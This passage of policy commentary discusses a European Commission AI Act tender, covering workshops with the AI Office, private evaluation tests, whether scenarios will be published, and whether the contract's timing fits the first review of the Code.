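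The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes workshops with the AI Office that will produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, though the tasks vary between parts of the tender. Contractors will also develop a reporting template, and tests that the Commission will keep private. Private tests make it harder for providers to train models just to pass them, but they don't show providers what a good assessment looks like. Publishing the scenarios would help with this, but it is not yet clear whether the AI Office will do so.

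The contract may also end too late to inform the first review of the Code. The independent experts who chaired the Code's drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first would fall in mid-2027, about 18 months before the contract ends, so the contractors would have to share early results for the review to use them.
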